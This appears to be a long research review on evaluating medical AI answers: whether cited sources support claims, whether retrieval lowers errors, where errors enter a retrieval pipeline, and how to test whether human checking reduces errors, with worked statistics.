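A link that fails to open may still be genuine, because some sites block programs or charge for access. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked AI tools to find 102 known articles on a weather pattern. Claude Code, a coding agent, found 15 on the open web and 79 after a researcher logged in through a university library. An automatic grader without a subscription has the same difficulty with medical journals. If it skips the sources it cannot open, its support rate describes only those that are free to read.

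The next check is whether the source covers the subject of the claim. A page about ibuprofen in pregnancy passes this check for the woman in week 26 even if it never mentions a week. Language models can also overestimate how relevant a document is to a subject. When Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of 102 articles, the tools identified the 18 that discussed the weather pattern in substance, but they also put between 40% and 79% of the 84 that only mentioned it in passing into the same group. Nobody has shown that the rate is similar in medicine, but a model could make the same mistake with a paper that names a drug once in its introduction.

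### Testing support with SourceCheckup

SourceCheckup is the most detailed test of citation support in medicine. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, April 2025) covers 800 questions, seven language models and about 58,000 pairs of claims and sources. The 2024 preprint of this paper used 1,200 questions and five models, and describes the procedure step by step.

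Wu and colleagues collected the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, UpToDate's articles for physicians, and pages from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, so the test did not use old exam questions that the models might have memorised. Each tested model then wrote a short answer and listed its sources. GPT-4 split the answer into claims, a program downloaded the text from each link, and GPT-4 compared every claim with every source.

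SourceCheckup counted a claim as supported if at least one source in the answer backed it. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because some models put a footnote after each statement and others put all their links at the end. The rule is lenient. If an answer cites a page on children's doses for the 20-week limit on ibuprofen but lists the FDA warning further down, SourceCheckup counts the claim as supported, even though a reader who follows the citation won't find the limit there. *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) uses a stricter design, in which a smaller model checks each citation against the sentence that carries it.

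The result depends on GPT-4's judgement, so the researchers compared its verdicts with those of three doctors on 284 pairs. GPT-4's verdict matched the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time. The doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time on average, but each doctor's vote helped form the majority, so GPT-4's agreement with individual doctors is a better comparison. GPT-4's verdicts matched those of individual doctors 81% to 88% of the time, and any two doctors agreed 83% to 88% of the time, so GPT-4 was about as consistent with a doctor as another doctor was on this task. GPT-4's agreement with the doctors may be inflated, because the preprint describes them as scoring whether its decision was correct, and people who see a verdict before forming their own tend to agree with it more.

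The doctors also reviewed 110 cases in which GPT-4, acting as the checker, had found no support for a claim made by GPT-4 with web search, and they agreed in 105. They did not do a similar review of the claims from that system that GPT-4 had judged supported, so the true share of unsupported claims could be higher than reported.

In the published study, about 30% of the claims made by GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. Across the seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are out of date.

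Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an account by four of the researchers, describes an answer by GPT-4 with search that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The cited source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less energy. Another answer stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but its source had concluded the opposite. Both sources were on the right subject, so a reader who skimmed them might have thought they supported the answers.

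Results were also much worse on questions like those the public asks. GPT-4 with search gave fully supported answers to close to 80% of the questions drawn from the Mayo Clinic, compared with about 30% of those from Reddit. The Reddit questions were more open-ended, and answering them often required several kinds of source.

### From claims to answers

Failures of support add up over an answer in the same way as factual errors. If each claim fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with m claims contains at least one failure is

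1 − (1 − p)^m

If 3% of claims fail the check and each answer makes ten claims, 26% of answers would contain at least one failed claim (1 − 0.97^10), assuming failures are independent. The share would be only 3% if every claim failed in the affected answers, and 30% if no answer had more than one failure. A 3% failure rate per claim could therefore mean that anywhere from 3% to 30% of answers are affected, and only data on whole answers can narrow that range.

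In the SourceCheckup preprint, answers from GPT-4 with search made 6.18 claims on average, and their citations supported 69.4% of the claims. If claims failed independently, about 10% of answers would be fully supported (0.694^6.18). The observed share was 54%, so unsupported claims cluster heavily in the same answers.

Part of the reason is that GPT-4 gave no sources in over 20% of its answers, so every claim in those answers counted as unsupported. If the share was exactly 20% and those answers were of average length, about 87% of the claims in the other answers would have been supported. The calculation can be repeated for the answers that cited sources alone.

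| | Fully supported answers |
|---|---|
| Expected if all failures were independent | 10% |
| Expected if a fifth of answers had no sources and failures in the rest were independent | 33% |
| Observed | 54% |

Answers without sources explain about half of the gap. Differences in length explain a little more, because a short answer has fewer claims that could lack support. But even if half the answers had two claims and half had ten, the expected figure would rise only from 33% to about 40%. The rest of the gap probably arises because some questions have no good source, so most of what the model writes about them will lack support.

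A quick check is more useful because unsupported claims cluster in the same answers. Excluding answers with no sources, a flawed answer had roughly two or three unsupported claims out of six. Someone who checked one random claim in a flawed answer would find a problem about 40% of the time, compared with about 16% if each flawed answer had only one. A checker who finds one unsupported claim also has good reason to look up all the others.

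### Later audits

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. The 130 research queries were not specifically about health. A program extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page. The researchers then measured whether the link worked, whether the page was on the subject, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. They call the last measure factual accuracy, but this report calls it citation support, because nobody checked whether the claims were true.

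For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the subject. The share of pages that supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 cited relevant pages most often, with 94% on the subject, but 48% supported the claim. A reader who opened a few links to see whether they looked right would have learned very little about whether the pages supported the claims.

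More searching made support worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on tool calls, the searches and page visits an agent may make, for two models:

| Limit on tool calls | Support, GPT-5.4 | Support, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. The researchers' method of matching claims to citations may also contribute, because their program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A model that wrote longer passages between citations would lose points for sentences that the citation may not have been meant to support.

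The grader is also less well tested than SourceCheckup's. The researchers, who work at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. The fall for GPT-5.4 is too steep to result from moderate noise in the grading, but the exact percentages are less certain.

A much smaller audit had a better result. *Evidotes* (2026) describes a prototype that adds scientific evidence and personal accounts to health posts and shows the quotations behind each claim. An expert found that individual quotations directly supported 43 of 50 claims (95% interval about 74% to 93%). Some of the other claims combined several sources, and the expert judged those medically accurate even though no single quotation supported them. The table compares these results with the corrected figure for Google's AI Overviews.

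| Audit | System | Questions | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 preprint | GPT-4 with web search | Health | 69% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o with web search | Health | About 70% |
| *Evidotes*, 2026 | Research prototype | Health | 86% |
| Onweller and colleagues, 2026 | 11 commercial models as research agents | General | 39% to 77% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, 2026 | Google AI Overviews | Health | 57% |

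The table does not establish a decline, because the studies defined support differently. SourceCheckup accepted support from any source in the answer, while Onweller and colleagues required it from the page cited for that claim. Support rates also depend on how partial support is counted. In *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (2024), people had rated 12,681 pairs of statements and citations, and found full support in 52%, partial support in 11% and none in 36%. The support rate is 52% if partial support is excluded and 64% if it is included. The later audits do establish that the problem SourceCheckup found persisted in newer models.

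### Trustworthy and current sources

A page can support a claim and still be a poor reason to believe it. For example, a manufacturer's page may well support a claim that its supplement works. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* examined 540 answers by Microsoft Copilot about dietary supplements, which contained 3,081 links. The researchers classed 73% of the links as unverified, and most of those led to unregulated medical sites such as blogs. Even their "verified" group is mixed, because it includes Wikipedia and the websites of food and drug manufacturers.

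Experts seem able to rate the reliability of sources consistently. In *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval*, three experts rated 45 references from ChatGPT and 268 from DeepSeek. Their chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.84 for ChatGPT's references and 0.94 for DeepSeek's. Both are well above the alpha of 0.51 for factuality in the study by Kim and colleagues, so rating sources appears to be easier than rating factuality, though the two studies differ too much for an exact comparison.

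It is harder to tell whether a source is current, partly because answers often leave out the date. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema*, health professionals gave ChatGPT's advice on lymphedema, a chronic swelling, an average score of 2.7 for dating its sources and 5.8 for neutrality. Even a visible date, like the one on the old ibuprofen label, helps only a checker who knows that the advice has changed.

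Articles in good journals can also contain unsound references. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers published between 2023 and early 2026, reports a rising rate of invented references in the peer-reviewed literature.

A claim that passes every check can still be wrong for the person who asked, and none of the checks finds an omission.

### Support and where the claim came from

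All of these checks compare a finished claim with a document, so they can't detect what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization, where the model answers from its training and then cites a document that happens to support the answer.

To see what makes a model cite, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small open one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated one. They had told the model to cite only when the document was relevant. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a method called activation patching, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation. Their measure, d, is the model's score for an opening square bracket, which begins a citation, minus its score for a full stop:

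effect = (d after patching − d with the unrelated document) / (d with the relevant document − d with the unrelated document)

An effect of 0 means that the copied values changed nothing, and 1 means that they fully restored the tendency to cite.

Although the question was identical in both runs, copying the internal values at the word "Uganda" from one run to the other could restore the citation or remove it. Early in its processing, the model apparently marks the name as one that also occurs in the document. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most influential. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on matching names between question and document, and may happen alongside the writing of the answer without depending on it. For the ibuprofen question, a model could therefore cite a passage largely because it mentions ibuprofen and pregnancy.

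This evidence covers only one small model answering very short factual questions with a single document. The researchers did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they have not shown that it ignored the document.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested the same idea by editing the passages given to a model, using a method from Wallat and colleagues. They gave another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a question and five passages, then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article was still among the passages.

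The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better, and one did slightly worse on the web pages.

Khan and Bhuyan describe the result as about one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions, but the experiment doesn't establish that rate for ordinary use. Nobody plants words in the passages during ordinary use, so the experiment measures how easily a citation can be moved. The share of ordinary citations that misstate a claim's origin could be higher or lower. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model that cites a passage containing the planted words may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

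For a reader who wants to know whether a claim is true, whether the cited document supports it matters more than where the model got it, because a supporting document is evidence either way. Apparent support can also change what a physician decides. The origin of a claim matters most to the people who maintain the system. If a hospital replaces the old ibuprofen label in its collection with the FDA warning, a model that took the week-30 limit from the label should now give week 20, but a model that learned the limit in training may still give week 30 and may cite the new warning for it.

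## Finding out whether retrieval lowers errors and where they enter

Developers add retrieval partly because they expect it to reduce errors. To test this, researchers have to run the same model with and without retrieval, because the error rate of the finished system doesn't show whether the model would have done just as well from its training alone.

### The same model with and without retrieval

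To test whether retrieval lowers errors, researchers can give one model the same questions with and without retrieved passages and keep everything else the same. If anything else changes, the result is hard to interpret. Hassan, Karim and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimizing Medical Question-Answering Systems* that Llama 2's accuracy on a set of biomedical research questions rose from 55.4% to 71.8% with both retrieval and extra training on medical questions. The training alone raised accuracy to 64.3%, so retrieval accounts for 7.5 of the 16.4 points.

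Only the questions whose verdict changes between the two runs show whether retrieval made a difference. If retrieval fixes b answers and breaks c, McNemar's test calculates

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If retrieval made no difference, McNemar's test with continuity correction would give a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose retrieval fixes 20 of 200 answers and breaks 8. The value is 4.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If retrieval fixes 40 and breaks 28, the net gain is still 12 answers, but the value is only 1.8. Readers can't see this difference when a study reports only accuracy with and without retrieval.

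Graders shouldn't know which answers used retrieval, because they may score those answers more generously if they expect retrieval to help, but this is hard to hide. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models about a German guideline on mouth cancer, with and without passages from it. They deleted the citations from every answer before three specialists graded them. The specialists still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time when asked which answers had used the guideline.

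Vollmer and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the retrieval logs and to an automatic grader, Claude Sonnet 5, which compared each answer with a prepared one. Nobody told the grader which answers had used retrieval, but it may have picked up the same signs as the specialists. The researchers acknowledge that its close agreement with the specialists doesn't show that it was unbiased. Other researchers who report blind grading may have the same problem without knowing it, unless they also asked their graders to guess which answers had used retrieval.

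### Assigning each error to a stage

When an answer is wrong, developers need to know which part of the system to repair. Suppose the system tells the woman in week 26 that ibuprofen is safe until week 30. If the search missed the FDA warning, a better search would fix the error. It would not help if the search found the warning but the model did not use it, or misread it, for example by applying the aspirin exception to ibuprofen.

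*Doctor-RAG* (2026) describes a sequence of checks for finding where an error entered. The reviewer first asks whether the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question. If they did, the model reasoned badly. If they didn't, the reviewer looks at the search queries. A sensible query that returned nothing useful points to a fault in the retriever, while a bad query points to a fault in the model that wrote it.

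Attributing errors to the search or the model also requires deciding how much of the needed evidence the search must find. *RAGExplorer* (2026) attributes an error to the search if the top-ranked passages contain less than 70% of the sentences known to be needed. It doesn't require all of them because systems often answer correctly from partial evidence. A higher threshold would count more errors as search errors and fewer as model errors.

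Programs can be unreliable at sorting errors by stage. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) reports a test in which a language model went through the stages in order and stopped at the first fault. The model chose the same stage as human annotators only 47.5% of the time, and it identified none of the errors caused by how software had split the documents. Another method in the same paper did considerably better.

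A more direct test is to give the model the right passage and ask again. If the answer is now correct, the error probably came from the search. When Vollmer and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the correct guideline section for each question, it scored 4.96 out of 5 for accuracy, and the grader found no hallucinations (invented or false claims).

Good passages don't help every model this much. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, chose 100 research questions for which an automatic grader judged the retrieved passages sufficient. Passages found by keyword search raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 41% to 66%, but the accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B fell from 38% to 35% with the same passages. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, the Llama model's accuracy fell to 26%. Random guessing would score about 33%, because the possible answers were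 yes, no and maybe.

*Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors a system made on questions from medical licensing exams. The system searches images of journal pages and can rewrite its query up to twice.

| Main cause of the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| No relevant page among the 100 kept | 36% |
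| The search found a relevant page, but the filter dropped it | 20% |
| A rewritten query drifted off the subject | 15% |
| The model had a relevant page and misread it | 30% |

About 70% of the errors therefore arose before the model had the right page to read. One person did all the sorting, so another reviewer might divide the errors differently.

Reviewers also need a separate category for faulty sources, because none of these categories covers an outdated document like the old ibuprofen label. Hassan and colleagues attributed a quarter of their system's remaining errors to outdated information in older documents.

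### The largest stage-by-stage study

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B each answer 200 questions with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements about the 800 answers. Half of the questions came from patients using an online consultation service, and half were modelled on the US medical licensing exam. For every question, the MedCPT retriever fetched 16 passages from PubMed, Wikipedia, StatPearls, medical textbooks and clinical guidelines.

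The search performed poorly. Of the passages it retrieved, 22% at least partly supported a statement that a correct answer needed to include. The share was 28% for the patients' questions and 15% for the exam questions, whose long case histories give the search more details to match. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages covered 33% of the required statements.

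The models then made poor use of what the search had found. On average, GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer. The models also added references from memory, which made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. The experts couldn't confirm the existence of 77% of the references Llama added.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant passages that the model cited | 49% | 28% |
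| Share of cited passages that were relevant | 41% | 43% |
| Answers with no factual error, without and with retrieval | 68.0%, 62.0% | 39.5%, 38.5% |
| Change in the share of statements that were correct | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Change in the share of must-have statements covered | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

The largest fall in factuality, 6 points for GPT-4o, is a net loss of 12 factual answers out of 200. That loss would be statistically significant by McNemar's test only if the verdict changed on 30 or fewer answers. More may well have changed, because the models' answers vary from run to run and the experts reached only moderate agreement on factuality. The study gives good evidence that this kind of retrieval didn't help, but weaker evidence that it made GPT-4o's answers less accurate.

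Irrelevant passages seem to have affected Llama more than GPT-4o. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were correct, and when it cited an irrelevant one, 85.5% were. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Part of the gap may exist because relevant passages are easier to find for easier subjects.

The completeness figures avoid this difficulty, because they compare the same must-have statements with and without retrieval. Where the search found support for a statement and Llama cited it, coverage rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Where the search found no support, coverage fell from 51.3% to 44.8%, so the irrelevant passages apparently led the model to leave out things it would otherwise have said. If s is the share of statements for which the model finds and cites support, a rough estimate of the overall change is

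change = s × gain − (1 − s) × loss

Retrieval breaks even when the share s equals loss / (gain + loss). That is about 50% for Llama, which gained 6.4 points and lost 6.5, and about 38% for GPT-4o, which gained 3.5 and lost 2.1. The actual share was a little over 23%, below both break-even points. The estimate leaves out statements for which the search found support that the model didn't cite, but coverage of those fell too.

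Some errors are easy to trace to the retrieved text. Asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama described the comic-book character of that name, because the search had returned pages about her. Asked for the safest single dose of Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, GPT-4o answered 400 mg. Several retrieved studies had used 400 mg as the standard adult dose, but a standard dose isn't necessarily the safest one. GPT-4o also correctly called a hormone level of 28 normal at first, then changed its answer because a retrieved passage gave an upper limit of 25 in a different context.

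The experts graded answers from only one retriever and two models from 2024. On multiple-choice benchmarks, Kim and colleagues also tried keyword search and a newer embedding model, and none was consistently best. A better retriever might still have changed the experts' results.

### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

Kim and colleagues then tested two fixes. The first was a filter that removes irrelevant passages before the model reads them. They built it by training Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' relevance labels. Of the passages the filter kept, 59% were relevant, and it kept 66% of all the relevant passages.

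The second repair changed the search query. The model first answers the question without passages, and the system then uses that answer, with its medical vocabulary, as the query. On one benchmark, the share of retrieved passages that the filter judged relevant rose from 13% to 32%. However, an error in the first answer can affect the search. If that answer gives week 30 as the limit for ibuprofen, the search is more likely to bring back the old label.

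The table shows Llama's accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks, with 32 retrieved passages:

| Benchmark | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | With filtering and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

The largest improvement, 12 points on MedMCQA, is measured against no retrieval, and standard retrieval had already achieved 9.2 of those points. The repairs made more difference on MedQA, where standard retrieval had lowered accuracy. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but nothing on the other three benchmarks, where it was already scoring well. These are the best results after trying several different numbers of passages, so a team that had to choose the number in advance might see a smaller gain.

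### Studies in which retrieval lowered errors

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on 213 outpatient prescriptions from a Chinese hospital. Qwen3-14B, an open model running on the hospital's own server, checked them for problems such as a wrong dose or a drug that didn't fit the diagnosis. The system used each drug's code to look up its package insert and gave the relevant sections to the model. This exact lookup can't return a page about the wrong drug if the codes are correct, and the system flags any drug it can't match.

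Senior pharmacists counted a hallucination whenever the model contradicted the package insert or established guidance. They found hallucinations in 42 prescriptions (19.7%) when the model didn't have the inserts and in 10 (4.7%) when it did. Adding the inserts eliminated hallucinations in 33 prescriptions and introduced one in another, a difference far larger than chance would explain (McNemar statistic 28.3). The true rates were probably higher in both conditions, because the pharmacists didn't check the model's reasons for approving a prescription.

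Two junior pharmacists also reviewed each prescription, one alone and the other with the system's alerts, and they swapped roles halfway through. More experienced pharmacists had decided that 62 of the 213 prescriptions were inappropriate.

| | Pharmacist alone | System alone | Pharmacist with system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% |
| Inappropriate prescriptions found | 55% | 100% | 98% |
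| Appropriate prescriptions passed | 94.0% | 90.1% | 96.7% |

The system raised 15 false alarms. The pharmacists dismissed 10 and accepted 5, and they also overrode one genuine alert. Average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12, not counting the 15 to 30 seconds the model spent on each prescription beforehand.

This result is encouraging for human checking, but the system flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, so Liu and colleagues couldn't test whether the pharmacists would notice a problem it missed. They warn that busy pharmacists may look less closely at prescriptions without an alert. The researchers also didn't test the pharmacists with the version that lacked package inserts, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from retrieval.

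The sample may also make the system look more accurate than it is. None of the prescriptions contained a clinically significant drug interaction, yet 8 of the 10 remaining hallucinations concerned interactions. About 80% of the alerts were correct because 29% of the prescriptions were inappropriate. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5% were inappropriate, about 35% of the alerts would be correct, and pharmacists would have many more false alarms to dismiss.

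Vollmer and colleagues also found a large improvement with retrieval. The share of answers with a hallucination fell from 42% to 4% across their five models, and from 28% to 4% for GPT-5. Answers with retrieval averaged 264 words instead of 484, which leaves less room for error, but the reduction in hallucinations remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

The size of that improvement depends on the grader. In an earlier round, the specialists flagged hallucinations in only 7.3% of answers from a version of GPT-5 that had the guideline, and in as few as 1.3% of answers from a model without it. Hassan and colleagues had two medical professionals check 100 answers, and the share with factual errors fell from 35% to 14% with retrieval. They used Llama 2 and Falcon, which are now very old models.

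### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how well the documents fit the questions. Vollmer and colleagues took their reference answers from the same guideline the system searched. About a third of their questions asked how strong a recommendation or its evidence was, and a model could hardly answer these without the guideline. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that retrieval raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 from 52% to 66%, but warns that its developers knew the questions and could choose documents to match.

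Nourbakhsh and colleagues show the effect of fit more directly by giving the same model different collections. On questions written from PubMed articles, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.7 without retrieval, 27.4 with PubMed abstracts and 19.9 with doctors' online replies to patients. The score measures how much wording an answer shares with an expert's, which is only a rough guide to correctness.

Even a suitable collection doesn't help if the search misses the relevant passages. In the mouth cancer study, the top five passages included the right part of the guideline about 92% of the time. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the 16 passages covered 33% of what the answers needed. The two figures measure different things, but the gap could explain much of the difference in outcome. Liu and colleagues largely avoided the problem by looking up drug codes.

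How much retrieval helps also depends on the strength of the model. Vollmer and colleagues found that retrieval added 0.94 points on a five-point accuracy scale for Mistral Small 3.2, but only 0.30 for GPT-5, too little to rule out chance. In CORA's benchmark tests, gains from retrieval were also smaller for stronger base models. A strong model can already supply much of what the passages contain without retrieval. GPT-5 still made far fewer false claims with the guideline, so a small gain in average accuracy can accompany a large reduction in errors.

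Weak models can gain more from a good passage, but they're also easier to mislead. In the multiple-choice tests by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 75.7% without retrieval to between 68.6% and 72.3% with it, depending on the collection. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found no significant gain from retrieval for two small models with four billion parameters each. The one with medical training was 6.8 points more accurate than the other. The paper suggests that exam questions mostly require reasoning about a case, so looking up a fact may not help much.

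Reviews haven't settled whether retrieval lowers errors. Vollmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a pooled effect of 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% interval 1.19 to 1.53). If this is an odds ratio, as the shape of the interval suggests, a model with 70% accuracy would reach about 76% with retrieval. But *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) still describes the comparative effectiveness of retrieval and extra training as unclear. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) had noted that the methods, and how to evaluate them, were not systematically understood.

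An average over such different systems is a poor guide to any one of them, and none of these comparisons includes a leading model released in 2026. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers use a small validation set to decide whether to add retrieval. A hospital could do this with its own documents and real questions from its staff, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the documents.

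## Designing a test of whether a human check lowers errors

Health authorities already rely on people to catch AI systems' errors. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, 13 of which dealt with scribes directly. In those 13, the main safeguard is that a clinician checks each note, which remains a draft until then. This guidance doesn't cover retrieval-grounded answers, because scribes write up consultations rather than answer questions. But a hospital that asks its staff to check such answers also assumes that a person who reads the text will find its errors.

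Atiku found much less about how to check a note. The documents contain warnings about made-up diagnoses, missing treatment steps and "does" written for "does not". Few state how long a careful review should take, or whether the clinician should compare the note with the recording, the transcript or memory. Atiku coded the documents alone and did not study whether checking works.

The same assumption underlies Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can miss wrong outputs and introduce errors of their own, so a test of human checking has to measure both.

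### What to count

The test should count the errors that reach the reader. Researchers often count edits instead, which are easier to measure. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, in which common measures included message length and edit distance (how much of the draft the clinician changed). A clinician could make many edits to the greeting of an answer about ibuprofen and still leave the incorrect week-30 limit in place. Correcting "30" to "20" would change only one character.

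Counting the errors that checkers notice doesn't show whether checking lowers errors either, because a checker may see that the limit looks wrong and replace it with another wrong number of weeks.

Researchers therefore need to have the final answers graded by people who don't know which ones were checked. These graders can be wrong too. One who still believes in the week-30 limit for ibuprofen, for example, would record a correction to week 20 as a new error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that if nobody knows how reliable the graders are, one verdict per answer generally can't establish the true accuracy, and it suggests repeated grading or expert review of disagreements.

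### When a check adds more errors than it removes

Let p be the share of answers that are wrong before the check. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that the checker puts right, and the false-change rate, f, is the share of right answers that the checker makes wrong. The residual error rate, the share still wrong after the check, is

residual error rate = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Suppose a checker catches and corrects a third of the wrong answers but makes 1% of the right answers wrong. Both numbers are illustrative, and measured catch rates vary widely. If 50 of 1,000 answers start out wrong, the checker corrects about 17 and introduces 9 or 10 new errors, which leaves about 43 wrong. If only 20 start out wrong, the checker corrects about 7 but introduces about 10 new errors, so the number of wrong answers rises to about 23.

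| Error rate before the check | Error rate after the check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 4.3% |
| 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 1.7% |

The check lowers errors only if it removes more than it adds, so pc must be larger than (1 − p)f. The break-even point is

p = f / (c + f)

which is about 2.9% here. A check that helps with a weak system can therefore do harm with a strong one, even if the checker is just as good in both cases.

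Speech recognition is an example of a weak system. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. With so many errors to remove, a few false changes would have had little effect on the result.

They matter much more for a system like the one in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, which gave advice to primary-care clinicians in Africa. Evaluators found fabricated or clinically inaccurate information in 50 of its 1,469 responses, or 3.4% (95% interval 2.5% to 4.5%). The illustrative checker would lower this rate to 3.2%. Since the interval includes the break-even point, researchers couldn't be sure that the check helped.

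The break-even point is also very sensitive to the false-change rate, f, which is hard to measure precisely. If a checker wrongly changes 3 of 300 right answers, the 95% interval for f is about 0.3% to 2.9%. With a catch rate of one third, the break-even point could be from about 1% to 8%. The formula also treats the catch rate as fixed, although people are more likely to miss rare errors, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes.

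A hospital can't assume that a reduction in errors measured on one system will be the same on another. The illustrative checker removes 5.9 percentage points of error from a system that is wrong 20% of the time, but only 0.7 points from one that is wrong 5% of the time. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) proves a related result for systems in which people review only some of the answers, and warns against comparing such gains between sets of answers with different error rates. If researchers publish c and f separately, a hospital can at least put its own error rate into the formula.

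Errors also differ in severity, and Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by both how severe harms are and how often they occur. Suppose a check removes three dangerous errors, such as a wrong dose of a blood thinner, and adds six trivial ones, such as a wrong publication year. The total rises by three, but most patients would still prefer the checked answers. Researchers should therefore have graders rate severity and report the residual rate of serious errors separately.

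### Choosing a design

A good system rarely makes errors, so a study that waits for them to occur gathers evidence slowly. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports on 50 drafts by a system called Y-KNOT-EDN. Only one contained an invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians worked from that draft, and five removed the error; the least experienced did not. The 95% interval for that catch rate is 44% to 97%, and all six physicians faced the same error.

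Researchers can deliberately add errors to the answers instead of waiting for errors to occur. They then know which errors the checker should find, and they can include enough to measure the catch rate. They also need to include unaltered answers to measure how often the checker makes a wrong change.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used both kinds of material to test an AI program that looks for mistakes in research papers. The program found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. No such rate could be calculated for the papers' own mistakes, because nobody knew how many there were. But people examined the 316 mistakes that the program reported in unaltered papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%).

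Seeded errors can give misleading results if they differ from the ones a system makes by itself. Suppose a researcher takes a correct answer about ibuprofen in pregnancy, changes week 20 to week 30 and leaves the link to the FDA warning in place. A checker who opens the link will find that error, but would probably miss the same error if the system had made it by citing the old label.

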